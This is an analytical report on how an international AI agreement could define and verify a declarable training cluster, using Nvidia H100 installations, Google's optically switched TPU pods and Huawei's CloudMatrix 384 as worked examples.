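# Defining a declarable AI training cluster when the interconnect is proprietary

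## What a cluster declaration is for and what it must describe

A cluster declaration is a formal list of the computers that a state or company holds for training artificial intelligence, including where they are and how much computation they can do. A developer trains an AI model by running a program that processes a very large body of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers. The largest models take thousands of specialised processors working together for months. Most researchers who draft international agreements on advanced AI propose to limit or monitor training. A state that signed such an agreement would have to declare its hardware to the other parties, and inspectors would compare the list with what they found.

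The hard term to define is "cluster". Inspectors can count processors, but a cluster is a number of processors on one network, and the network's owner may be able to change how many are connected from one day to the next. Google and Huawei both design their own AI processors and the networks between them, and such changes are part of normal operation in their largest machines.

### Why an agreement would count chips

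An AI chip is a processor built mainly for AI calculations, such as Google's TPU, Huawei's Ascend or Nvidia's H100. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on fractional numbers. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a single H100 about 3,200 years at full speed. It would take 25,000 H100s a little under four months if each reached 40 per cent of full speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scale, defining large-scale use as thousands of AI chips for several months.

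The chips must also exchange data constantly. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes, enough to fill 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training needs several times more room for intermediate results. Developers therefore split a model across many chips, which pass partial results to one another at every layer of the calculation. They also run many copies of the split model on different data, and the copies regularly pool their corrections to the parameters. A chip that is waiting for data does no work, so the speed of the links limits how many chips a developer can usefully put on one run. The limit is not strict, because copies can pool their corrections less often and use slower links, though training is then less efficient. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to rule out "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as well as hidden data centres.

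Chips are easier to inspect than software. A trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy quickly and keep on a few disks, and the training code is smaller still, whereas chips draw electricity, give off heat and come from very few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain in which the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used alongside them, and one firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. It concludes that an inspectorate could track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre. Chips already in use are harder to track, and declarations matter most for these. Under the paper's scheme, states declare their existing capacity when they join, which brings most of it under control, and inspectors then search for whatever the declarations left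 out.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, and seven of them include a registry of chip locations. One of the most detailed comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, and verify the cap by tracking AI chips.

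Proponents acknowledge that the approach weakens if developers learn to reach a given capability with less computation, because a violation then needs fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden facilities would be the first part of the regime to become intractable. Counting hardware is therefore most useful while dangerous training still needs large installations. Baker and colleagues do not address whether a cap on computation would reduce the danger at all, which they say needs its own analysis.

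### From the chip to the site

The levels of hardware are easiest to tell apart in an ordinary installation of Nvidia H100s, like those cloud companies began to build in 2023. Suppose a company has 16,384 H100s at one site.

The chip is one packaged part, but the package may contain two or more dies, the separate pieces of silicon, so a treaty needs to define even "chip". Eight chips sit in a host, a server whose ordinary processors load data and hand out work. Hosts stand in racks, steel cabinets that supply power and cooling. Nvidia's reference layout puts four hosts in a rack, though an operator with less power or cooling may fit fewer.

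The network, which engineers call the fabric, has two parts. The scale-up network is the faster part and lets chips read each other's memory directly. In the H100 server it consists of Nvidia's NVLink connections, which run through switch chips inside the server and let each H100 send about 450 gigabytes a second. The scale-out network is the slower data-centre network that connects the scale-up groups. It runs over cables to separate switches and usually gives each H100 about 50 gigabytes a second. An H100 therefore takes about 22 milliseconds to send ten gigabytes within its server and 200 milliseconds to send them to another server, so developers keep the heaviest exchanges within a server.

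The site is the set of buildings that one operator runs in one place on a common power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, which would put this site at roughly 16 megawatts.

| Level | In this installation | Chips in each | Number on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | One H100 | 1 | 16,384 |
| Host | One server | 8 | 2,048 |
| Scale-up group | The same eight chips, on NVLink | 8 | 2,048 |
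| Rack | Four hosts | 32 | 512 |
| Scale-out network | Hosts on a common set of switches | Up to 16,384 | One or more |
| Site | Everything on the common power supply | 16,384 | 1 |

The operator chooses the number that the table gives as "one or more". For example, it could set its switches so that the site runs as four separate networks of 4,096 chips, for four customers. The configured size, meaning the number of chips currently joined, is then 4,096. The attainable size, meaning the largest number the operator can join without installing new hardware, is 16,384 if the cables and switch ports between the four networks are already in place.

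So even an ordinary Nvidia site has a size that a technician can change with a few commands, though the change affects only the slower network. Nvidia fixed the scale-up group at eight chips when it built the server, so that group's configured and attainable sizes are the same, and an inspector can open the server and count the chips.

### When one firm designs the whole machine

Nvidia also designs chips, links, switches and software, but it sells them to many customers and publishes their specifications. If a company declares 2,048 standard Nvidia servers, an inspector can look them up, and a laboratory could buy one and take it apart. Google designs its TPUs and their network largely for its own data centres. Huawei sells its machines as well as running them in its own cloud, but the network design is still its own. When the designer is also the operator, the best evidence of what the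 network can do comes from the company whose declaration is being checked.

The fast group no longer matches a single box, either. Google's scale-up network can span many racks, and optical switches connect part of it for each job. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips across many racks in one scale-up network. An inspector looking at a single rack cannot tell where such a machine ends. Where switches can regroup the chips, the fast network's configured size can also differ from its attainable size. In the Nvidia example, this was true only of the slow network.

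Control software adds another difficulty. Suppose the operator declares that its switches join at most 4,096 chips. From outside, no one can tell whether that limit comes from the number of ports, which an inspector can count, or from software that the operator wrote and can rewrite.

Product names are also a poor basis for a definition. "Pod" and "supernode" are product terms, and the firm that coined a term can apply it to a machine of a different size in the next generation. A treaty that used them would let a party move the threshold by renaming its equipment. Proprietary hardware does have an advantage, because a firm that designs, installs and runs its own chips probably has better records of where each one is than exist for chips sold through distributors and resellers.

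### Declaring, checking and monitoring

An agreement on training would involve declaring hardware, checking the declaration and monitoring computation, which proposals often discuss together. To declare its hardware, a party lists its units, with the location and capacity of each. Inspectors then check that the listed units exist and match their descriptions, and that the party has left none out. Monitoring means finding out what the chips do, for example whether a site served a finished model to customers, as its owner claimed, or trained a new one. The definition of a unit is part of declaring and checking hardware, while monitoring is a separate field with its own instruments.

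Baker and colleagues similarly separate verifying that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules from verifying that there are no undeclared uses. The second task includes accounting for the known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. Their instruments are security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They expect that a determined state could get round the technical instruments until research has made substantial progress, but inspectors can count servers without that research.

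However, monitoring does depend on the list. One method that Baker and colleagues describe compares the total computation in an operator's declared workloads with the total that sensors at the data centre indicate. The two totals can match at every site with sensors while the operator trains a prohibited model in a hall it never listed. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus more on preventing cheating at monitored facilities than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones, so the part of the problem that depends on declarations is less developed.

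### Five tests for a declared unit

The declared unit is what a party must list, with its location and capacity, and what inspectors check. Candidates range from a single chip to everything one owner holds. Five tests for these candidates follow from the purpose of a declaration.

An inspector must be able to count the unit. It needs a physical boundary, and preferably a serial number, so that two inspectors visiting the same hall on the same day get the same count. An H100 host meets this requirement easily, but a "cluster" whose boundary exists only in switch settings does not.

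The declared number must stay the same when a site is rewired, as long as no equipment has arrived or left. If the rule were to count separate networks, a single command could change the 16,384-chip site from four units to one. Attainable size is steadier than configured size, but it stays constant only if the parties agree on what counts as new hardware. They could disagree even about a spare cable in storage.

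The owner must not be able to split the unit to fall under a threshold. Suppose a treaty covers every network of more than 10,000 chips. A company could divide its site into two networks of 8,192, declare neither, and join them on the day the training run starts. It could achieve much the same by giving ownership of each half to a different subsidiary. Koopmanschap and Barten say the regime must monitor all combinations of chips above the threshold. Taken literally, this is very broad, because any two small computer rooms are a combination. A usable rule has to cover the divided site but not scattered machines that nobody could use for one large run.

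The unit used in a declaration must be comparable across chip makers. Eight H100s, eight TPUs and eight Ascend chips do different amounts of work, and makers put different numbers of chips in a host or a rack, so a count alone favours whoever builds fewer, faster chips. The declaration needs a common measure of capacity alongside the count, such as Total Processing Performance, the US export-control measure, on which an H100 scores 15,840.

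Finally, inspectors must be able to check the unit without learning trade secrets. Baker and colleagues worry most about models, data and code, which an inspector could steal or leak. With a proprietary network, the switch design and control software also need protection. Counting labelled servers reveals little of this, although a government may consider the total sensitive. Proving that a network cannot grow beyond its declared size could require reading the control software, so requiring a unit that survives rewiring is in tension with protecting trade secrets.

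A drafter who has to compromise can do so most safely on the rules for comparing clusters, because the parties can correct a conversion factor later. The rules against splitting a cluster are the worst place to compromise, because a loophole there exempts whole installations, and the other parties may never learn that those installations exist.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No agreement between states publicly known to be in force requires a party to declare its AI chips or computing capacity. The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the United States and China, and neither government has publicly put hardware declarations on the agenda.

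The two countries had already reached an understanding on AI in nuclear command and control in November 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper on the website of Sandia National Laboratories, proposed building on it. The present dialogue dates from the Beijing summit of May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced it as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first made no matching statement. In September the White House confirmed it under the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House had not defined an incident, and quoted the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning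 against any "drift toward global governance".

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models before release, human control of the technology, and direct alerts about serious incidents, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the alert channel was working yet.

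Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to a Chinese state news agency account carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent reported an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). At the summit, he had told the assembled leaders that the United States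 would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Chips are a subject of trade restrictions between the two governments. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Beijing may well be slow to give Washington a list of its computing sites while that dispute continues.

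Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which convenes scientists from China and the West on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary ways to verify them. It adds that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing. A statement that a given site holds 16,384 chips of a given type is about as concrete as such claims get, provided that both sides define "site" and "chip" the same way.

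## How Google's optical switches make cluster size a setting

Google's TPU halls are harder to describe in those terms. An inspector can count the chips, but a hall that held one machine of 9,216 chips in the morning can hold a hundred smaller machines by the afternoon without anyone touching a cable. Since the fourth generation of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip Google designs, entered service in 2020, optical switches have connected the racks of a TPU machine, and Google's software reconfigures them for each job. Google's engineers have published much of the design, so a drafter can work out which limits on machine size come from hardware and which are settings.

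### From the chip to the cube

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth generation of Google's TPU chips. Four TPUs share a circuit board and a host, and sixteen hosts and their boards fill a rack, so each rack holds 64 chips. The cabling connects them as a 4×4×4 block, which Google calls a cube. Each chip has six links, one each to its left, right, front, back, upper and lower neighbours. The links inside the rack are copper.

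Google kept the copper-wired block to a single rack because electrical links have a short reach and optical ones cost more than ten times as much. The next size its engineers considered, 8 × 8 × 8, has 512 chips and would spread over several racks.

Each chip on the surface of the cube has at least one link that does not connect to another chip in the rack. There are 16 of these links on each of the six faces, and all 96 leave the rack on optical fibre. Every TPU contains its own router, which forwards data meant for other chips, so a TPU rack needs no separate switch chips like those Nvidia puts in its servers.

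### The switches between the cubes

An optical circuit switch tilts tiny mirrors to direct light from one fibre to another, without reading the data the light carries. Google's switch, Palomar, uses cameras and image processing to aim its mirrors, according to *Mission Apollo* (2022), a paper by Google engineers. Jouppi and Swing (2023), in *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support*, add that a direct light path uses less power and causes less delay than an electrical switch, and has no congestion.

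Google wants the cubes to form a torus, a grid in which the chips at the two ends of each row are also connected, closing the row into a ring. To close a ring, one switch has to receive the fibres from both ends of the row. Google therefore connects the fibres from matching positions on a cube's left and right faces to the same switch, and does the same for front and back and for top and bottom. Each cube's 96 fibres make 48 pairs, so the cube uses two ports on each of 48 switches. A Palomar switch has 128 ports for this purpose, plus eight spares for testing and repairs, so it can connect 64 cubes. At 64 chips per cube, that makes the 4,096 chips of a TPU v4 pod.

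Every cube connects to every switch, so software can make any two cubes neighbours, wherever they are in the hall. The number of switch ports limits the cluster to 64 cubes, plus perhaps four more (256 chips) if the operator gave up the spare ports. Someone could therefore work out the maximum size of a TPU v4 cluster by counting ports.

Google released Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, in 2025. *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025) describes racks of 64 chips that again form cubes, with 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips, in the largest machine. The cubes have 13,824 fibres in total. If each cube still connects to 48 switches, every switch needs 288 ports, more than twice as many as in a TPU v4 pod, so Google must have used larger switches or more of them. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the TPU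 v4 wiring again but gives no port count for Ironwood. Anyone can therefore derive the maximum size of a TPU v4 pod from published numbers, but the only basis for Ironwood's 9,216-chip maximum is Google's own statement.

The table gives the largest pod of each training generation. The figures up to Ironwood come from that 2026 history, except the year for TPU v4. The history gives 2021, but the table uses 2020, the year of first deployment in the 2023 paper. The last row comes from Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*.

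| Training chip | In service or announced | Chips in a pod | Shape of the network | Cubes of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 256 | Flat grid, fixed cables | None |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 1,024 | Flat grid, fixed cables | None |
| TPU v4 | 2020 | 4,096 | Three dimensions, optical switches | 64 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 8,960 | Three dimensions, optical switches | 140 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 9,216 | Three dimensions, optical switches | 144 |
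| TPU 8t | 2026 | 9,600 | Three dimensions, optical switches | 150, if the cube is unchanged |

The sixth generation, Trillium, is missing because Google aimed it mainly at running finished models. Google Cloud lists 256 chips for its pod.

In TPU v2 and v3, the cables fixed the size of the machine, so configured and attainable size were nearly the same. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024), an account by Google engineers of how they run TPU v4, mentions an exception, a variant of TPU v3 that combined four pods into a mesh of 4,096 chips with limited routing between them.

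### How a job gets its slice

A slice is the part of a pod that Google joins for one job. Suppose a researcher asks for 512 chips in an 8 × 8 × 8 torus. According to Zu and colleagues, Borg, the program that schedules work in Google's data centres, picks eight free cubes and publishes its choice. A second program, the Pod Manager, regularly checks Borg for these requests. It gives each cube a place in a 2 × 2 × 2 arrangement and works out which faces must be connected. This takes eight connections in each of the 48 switches, 384 in all. The Pod Manager sends commands only for connections that differ from the current settings, and the switches turn their mirrors to make them. If a connection can't be made, for example because of a hardware fault, the Pod Manager rejects the group and Borg proposes another.

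Once the light paths are in place, Borg sends the job's program to the 128 hosts. Each host first runs a health check, which includes a small sample workload. A software library called libtpunet then traces the links between chips, confirms that the shape matches the request, numbers the chips and loads a routing table into each one. The routes and the shape of the slice stay fixed until the job ends, although Jouppi and colleagues noted in 2023 that the switches don't require the shape to stay fixed.

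Mirror positions and routing tables therefore define the boundary of the 512-chip machine, and Google's software sets both. The other cubes in the pod have no path into the slice. The 2023 paper presents this as a security benefit for customers who share a pod and compares it to an air gap. A job of fewer than 64 chips needs no optical connections because it fits inside one rack.

Google's optical switches move their mirrors in milliseconds, according to both the 2023 paper and Zu and colleagues. This is consistent with *PULSE* (2020), a paper on a competing design, which gives about 27 milliseconds for optical switches of this mirror type in general. The whole regrouping procedure takes much longer because it includes scheduling, health checks and loading the program, and Zu and colleagues give no total for it. The nearest published indication is a slide in *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy,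 2025) that plots the power a large training run draws over several months and labels the gap between an interruption and the restart "minutes". Even if regrouping took an hour, an operator could regroup a hall after an inspector arrived at the gate and before the inspector reached the first rack.

Google also regroups its chips routinely. Its TPU v4 pods receive thousands of training jobs a day, and the switches in one pod make many tens of thousands of new connections in that time. On a day in November 2022 that Google sampled, 29 per cent of the slices were smaller than a cube, 14 per cent were exactly one cube, and about 8 per cent had between 2,048 and 3,072 chips. A declaration of configured size on that day would have listed many machines of very different sizes, most of which would soon have ceased to exist.

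Hardware failures can change which machines belong to a slice during a job. Zu and colleagues report that 0.08 per cent of the TPU machines in an average pod fail each day, which is almost one machine a day in a pod of 1,024. Monitoring software detects the fault, the job saves its state if it can, and Borg restarts the job from the last saved copy on healthy cubes. Technicians or automatic tools then repair the broken machine. Gupta and Krishnan report that Ironwood's control software bypasses the faulty cube and connects a designated spare.

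Switches fail less often, with roughly one failure every seven weeks in a pod of 48 switches, but each failure affects every cube. Each cube loses one of the sixteen links on each of two opposite faces, and the chips route data around the missing links. In Google's tests on nine workloads, this slowed training by 0.5 to 8.6 per cent.

A list of the cubes in one long training run would thus go out of date within days, but a list of the cubes in the hall would stay current for longer, because a swap moves no equipment until a technician removes a broken part.

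### Why Google built it this way

Google adopted optical switches mainly for reliability. Training usually needs every chip in the slice at once, so one failed host stops the whole job. A 1,024-chip job uses 256 hosts. If each host is available 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all 256 are available only about 8 per cent of the time. In a machine with fixed cables, the scheduler must find a block of neighbouring hosts that are all healthy, and such blocks are rare.

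With the switches, the job can use any 16 healthy cubes. If each of a cube's 16 hosts is available the same 99 per cent of the time, the whole cube is healthy about 85 per cent of the time, so on average 54 or 55 of a pod's 64 cubes are healthy. That is enough for three 1,024-chip jobs, which need 48 cubes, with the rest in reserve. The 2023 paper likewise put the pod's useful output at 75 per cent for slices of that size, whether hosts were available 99.0 or 99.5 per cent of the time. Without the switches, hosts would have to be available 99.9 per cent of the time to get reasonable results.

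The same reasoning explains why an Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips instead of 8,192, a power of two. Google added 16 cubes so that a pod can run four jobs of 2,048 chips (32 cubes each), a popular size, and still have spares. The extra 1,024 chips can replace failed ones or do other work, and a declaration has to count them either way.

Zu and colleagues measured working pods and found that on TPU v4 the chance of finding the chips for a job stayed at about 94 per cent for jobs of up to some 50 cubes, or 3,200 chips, and fell for larger ones. On TPU v3 it had dropped steeply as jobs approached 1,024 chips. Routing around failed switches raised the TPU v4 figure to 99.98 per cent. These are Google's own numbers, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurements, but simple probability also predicts a large gain.

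The optical switches also improved performance. Jouppi and colleagues report that the ring connections double the capacity between the two halves of a slice compared with an open grid. An operator can choose the shape of the slice, for example a long 4 × 4 × 32 for a model split by layers, or a compact 8 × 8 × 8 for one in which all chips exchange data with all others. In their examples, changing both the shape and the way the model is split made training 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast. A twisted version of the torus, which shifts some of the ring connections, raised the rate of all-to-all exchange by 63 per cent on a 128-chip slice and by 31 per cent on a 256-chip slice. The optical system accounted for less than 5 per cent of the machine's cost and less than 3 per cent of its power.

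The switches also let Google install a pod gradually. A TPU v3 pod could not be used until all 1,024 chips and their cables had arrived and passed testing. With the switches, each new cube can start work as soon as its own 64 chips are ready. A half-filled pod therefore has open ports for racks that may not have been delivered yet. Whether those ports add to the pod's attainable size depends on what the parties agree to call new hardware.

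These are all ordinary commercial reasons, and a flexible network costs little, so a rule cannot treat frequent rewiring or surplus ports as a sign that an operator means to cheat. The practice may spread, although according to the TPU history, Google was believed to be the only company using optical circuit switches this way as of June 2026.

### A pod as one computer

Each Ironwood chip has 192 gibibytes of fast memory next to the processor, so a pod of 9,216 chips has 1,769,472 gibibytes. Google states this as 1.77 petabytes, but it is 1.9 petabytes in decimal units, so a declaration form should specify the unit. A trillion-parameter model that takes up 2,000 gigabytes would fit into that memory roughly 900 times.

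Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy describe this memory as "directly addressable". A program on one chip can write data to the memory of any other chip in the slice, and the network hardware carries out the transfer without help from the host processors. Google's compiler, the software that turns a training program into instructions for the chips, treats the slice as one machine with one large memory and automatically divides the work among the chips.

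The likeness has limits. In the design Google has developed since TPU v2, a chip can write to another chip's memory but cannot read from it, so software has to make sure the right data arrives in time. Distance also matters. The bandwidth the 2026 history gives for an Ironwood pod fits a torus of 16 × 24 × 24 chips, in which the two most distant chips are 32 links apart.

Chips also share memory only within a slice. On TPU v4, each job has sole use of its links and no connection to other jobs, so 4,096 chips share memory only when one job has the whole pod. Google Cloud's customer documentation, *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, lists common slices from 4 to 2,048 chips. A 2,048-chip slice is already a very large computer, but only Google decides when to join all 9,216 chips into a single slice.

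Chips communicate much more slowly beyond the pod. According to the same documentation, each Ironwood chip can exchange 1,200 gigabytes a second over the fast network, or 600 in each direction. Over the data-centre network it can exchange 100 gigabits a second, or 12.5 gigabytes. The fast network is therefore about 48 times as fast, compared with nine times in an H100 server. An Ironwood chip needs about 17 milliseconds to send ten gigabytes over the fast network if it uses all six of its links, and 800 milliseconds over the data-centre network. This drop in speed gives the pod a physical boundary, which makes it a tempting unit for a treaty.

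### Training across pods and sites

Google has trained models across more than one pod since TPU v4. Jouppi and Swing show how it trained PaLM, a 2022 language model, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two pods for 56 days. The pods exchanged data over the data-centre network. The same slides mention up to eight pods "in a single cluster", which would be 32,768 chips. Google was therefore already using "cluster" for a group of chips several times larger than the optical switches could join.

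Jupiter, the data-centre network, connects Google's servers and storage of every kind. Google Cloud describes it as a large array of commodity Ethernet switches under central software control. Google uses optical circuit switches in Jupiter too. The abstract of *Lightwave Fabrics*, a Stanford EE talk by a Google engineer, describes reconfigurable optical networks in production for both data-centre traffic and machine learning. Software can therefore change the shape of both the fast and the slow network that TPUs use.

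A run can cross such a slow connection because each pod holds at least one complete copy of the model, so only the corrections to the parameters travel between pods. For a model with a trillion parameters, each exchange is 2,000 gigabytes. Each TPU v5p chip has 50 gigabits a second on the data-centre network, so a pod of 8,960 chips can send 56,000 gigabytes a second. Under ideal conditions, the exchange takes about 36 milliseconds. Between distant sites, the available fibre would probably be the limit, and the exchange would take longer.

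Google has since extended the method to several sites. According to the 2026 history by Jouppi and colleagues, which cites Google's technical report on the model, Google trained Gemini 2.5 on multiple TPU v5p pods of 8,960 chips each, in multiple data centres. The pods worked in step and pooled their corrections during training. Two pods would total 17,920 chips, but Jouppi and colleagues give neither the number of pods nor the distance between the sites. They write in their conclusion that such training can span several regions.

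Google reports a goodput of 93 per cent for Gemini 2.5, against 97 per cent for Gemini 1.0, which it trained on TPU v4 at a smaller scale. Goodput here is the share of normal training progress that remains after the time lost to errors and failures, so the larger run lost about 7 per cent. Goodput does not measure how much faster the same chips would have trained in one pod or one building, and none of these papers makes that comparison.

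Even so, a treaty that set its threshold by pod or by site would have missed the full size of this run, because each site would have correctly reported only its own pods.

### The eighth generation

Google announced two successors to Ironwood in April 2026, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i mainly for serving trained models. A TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips, only 4 per cent more than an Ironwood pod, and Gupta and Mugazambi say that its fast network has twice the bandwidth of Ironwood's. Optical switches still connect the pod as a three-dimensional torus, and software can still form slices of any size.

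A TPU 8t pod occupies 300 racks, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a conference talk. That works out to 32 chips a rack, half as many as in Ironwood. If Google kept the 64-chip cube, it now spans two racks. Under a treaty that defined the unit in 2025 as "one TPU rack", the unit's size would have halved within a year, for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

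The number of chips in a TPU 8i pod is also ambiguous. Google dropped the torus for this chip and instead connects eight four-chip boards into a group, then up to 36 groups through optical switches. That makes 1,152 chips, but Google lists up to 1,024 active chips per pod. The other 128 are presumably spares, so an operator could honestly declare either number.

The larger change is outside the pod, where TPU 8t uses a separate network called Virgo to connect pods. Earlier TPUs used Jupiter for this. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes three layers: the fast network inside each pod, Virgo between pods, and Jupiter for storage and for runs that extend over several sites. One Virgo network can join 134,000 chips, or about 14 pods. Google claims that Virgo gives each chip up to four times the previous bandwidth between pods,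 which would be about 50 gigabytes a second. The network inside the pod only doubled in speed, so it would be about 24 times as fast as Virgo, down from 48 times in the previous generation. The drop in bandwidth at the edge of the pod is still large, but it is shrinking, and a rule that relies on it may work less well over time.

Google also says that it can connect more than a million TPUs, or over a hundred pods, at several sites into one training cluster. This is a supplier's claim at a product launch, and Google has not described a run of that size in these announcements, though the Gemini training shows that the principle works at a smaller scale.

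Google's terms are too inconsistent to help a drafter much here. Gupta and Krishnan call four cubes a "pod" and the full 9,216 chips a "superpod", while the 2026 history calls the full machine a "pod". Google uses "cluster" even more loosely. In announcing TPU 8t, Gupta and Mugazambi describe scaling training "beyond a single cluster", then in the next sentence refer to more than a million chips "in a single training cluster".

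## How Huawei's supernodes spread one machine across many racks

Huawei also runs its fast network through many racks, but with electronic switches instead of optical ones. It calls a group of Ascend chips on such a network a supernode, or a SuperPoD in product names. The best-documented example is CloudMatrix 384. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe its hardware and measure its speed in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Most of them work for Huawei and the rest for SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models for customers, so these are the manufacturer's own results.

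### Sixteen racks and two layers of switches

A CloudMatrix 384 has 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 Kunpeng CPUs, Huawei's general-purpose processors. Each server holds eight Ascend chips and four CPUs, and the 48 servers fill 12 racks, four to a rack. Four more racks contain only switches, so an inspector who counted racks would get 16, though only 12 hold AI chips.

Unified Bus is Huawei's name for both the network and its protocol, the rules devices follow to address each other and exchange data. In an H100 server, the chips use NVLink to reach each other and a different standard, PCIe, to reach the CPUs. In CloudMatrix 384, the chips use Unified Bus to reach both each other and the CPUs, across all 48 servers.

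Each server has seven switch chips on its board, and all twelve processors connect to them. Each of these switch chips has 16 links that leave the server, each to a different switch chip in the switch racks. A server therefore has 112 outgoing links of 28 gigabytes a second, or 3,136 gigabytes a second in all. Its eight Ascend chips can send exactly that much, so the network is non-blocking, meaning they can all transmit to other servers at full speed at once. Data sent to another server passes through three switch chips, one in the sending server, one in a switch rack and one in the receiving server.

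The switch racks contain 112 switch chips, each with 48 ports, one for every server. All the ports are in use, so adding a 49th server with the same connections would require a different network design. As with TPU v4, the number of ports determines the maximum size, and an inspector could check it by counting the ports.

Zuo and colleagues calculate that a 352-chip supernode would need as many switches as the full machine and leave 8 per cent of the switches' capacity idle. An operator who declared 352 chips could add four servers later without buying more switches.

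Huawei Cloud's software can also give a customer part of the machine by combining servers into what Zuo and colleagues call "logical supernode instances", so the configured size is again a setting. Unlike cubes in separate TPU slices, however, the servers stay connected through the same switches, and their separation depends on the operator's configuration.

### Speed inside and between servers

Each Ascend 910C package contains two dies with their own network links, so Zuo and colleagues measured the speed per die. A die read data from another die's memory at 167 gigabytes a second within the same server and at 164 in a different server. It wrote data at 137 and 135 gigabytes a second, respectively. Traffic between Ascend chips and CPUs was a little slower, but it also lost less than 3 per cent of its speed when it left the server.

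The delay grew more. A 512-byte read took 1.2 microseconds inside the server and 1.9 between servers, and a write took 1.3 and 2.1. The two extra switch chips on the route probably account for much of the difference. Zuo and colleagues consider the effect negligible because most AI work depends on bandwidth. The arithmetic supports this for large transfers. Moving ten gigabytes takes about 25 milliseconds even at the chip's full rated speed, and the added delay is less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

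An H100 loses almost nine-tenths of its bandwidth when it sends data outside its server, while an Ascend 910C loses almost none until it sends data outside the supernode. That traffic uses a separate network that gives each chip 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, about an eighth of its Unified Bus speed. Sending ten gigabytes then takes 200 milliseconds, the same as between two H100 servers. CloudMatrix 384 therefore has a physical edge that instruments can detect, but the edge surrounds 16 racks instead of one server.

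### Why the published link rates differ

Published figures for the Ascend 910C's connection to Unified Bus range from 196 to 784 gigabytes a second, but they are consistent. They differ in whether they count one die or the whole chip, and one direction or both. Each die has seven transceivers that each run at 224 gigabits a second in each direction, for a total of 1,568 gigabits, or 196 gigabytes, a second each way. The chip has two dies, so its total is 392 gigabytes a second each way, or 784 in both directions combined. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* gives the 784 figure.

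*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a lower figure of 350, based on an outside estimate of the machine's performance. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces the estimates, including 2,800 gigabits (350 gigabytes) a second per chip in one direction. That matches 14 links at 200 gigabits each, while Huawei's 392 gigabytes matches the same 14 links at 224. The likely reason for the difference is that 224 is the raw signalling rate and 200 is the usual nominal data rate after error correction, though this is an inference from the numbers.

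| Gigabytes a second | What the figure counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 196 | One die, one direction | Zuo and colleagues |
| 328 | One chip reading from other servers, if both dies reach their measured speed at once | Calculated from Zuo and colleagues |
| 350 | One chip, one direction, 14 links at 200 gigabits | SemiAnalysis estimate |
| 392 | One chip, one direction, 14 links at 224 gigabits | Zuo and colleagues |
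| 784 | One chip, both directions | Tom's Hardware |

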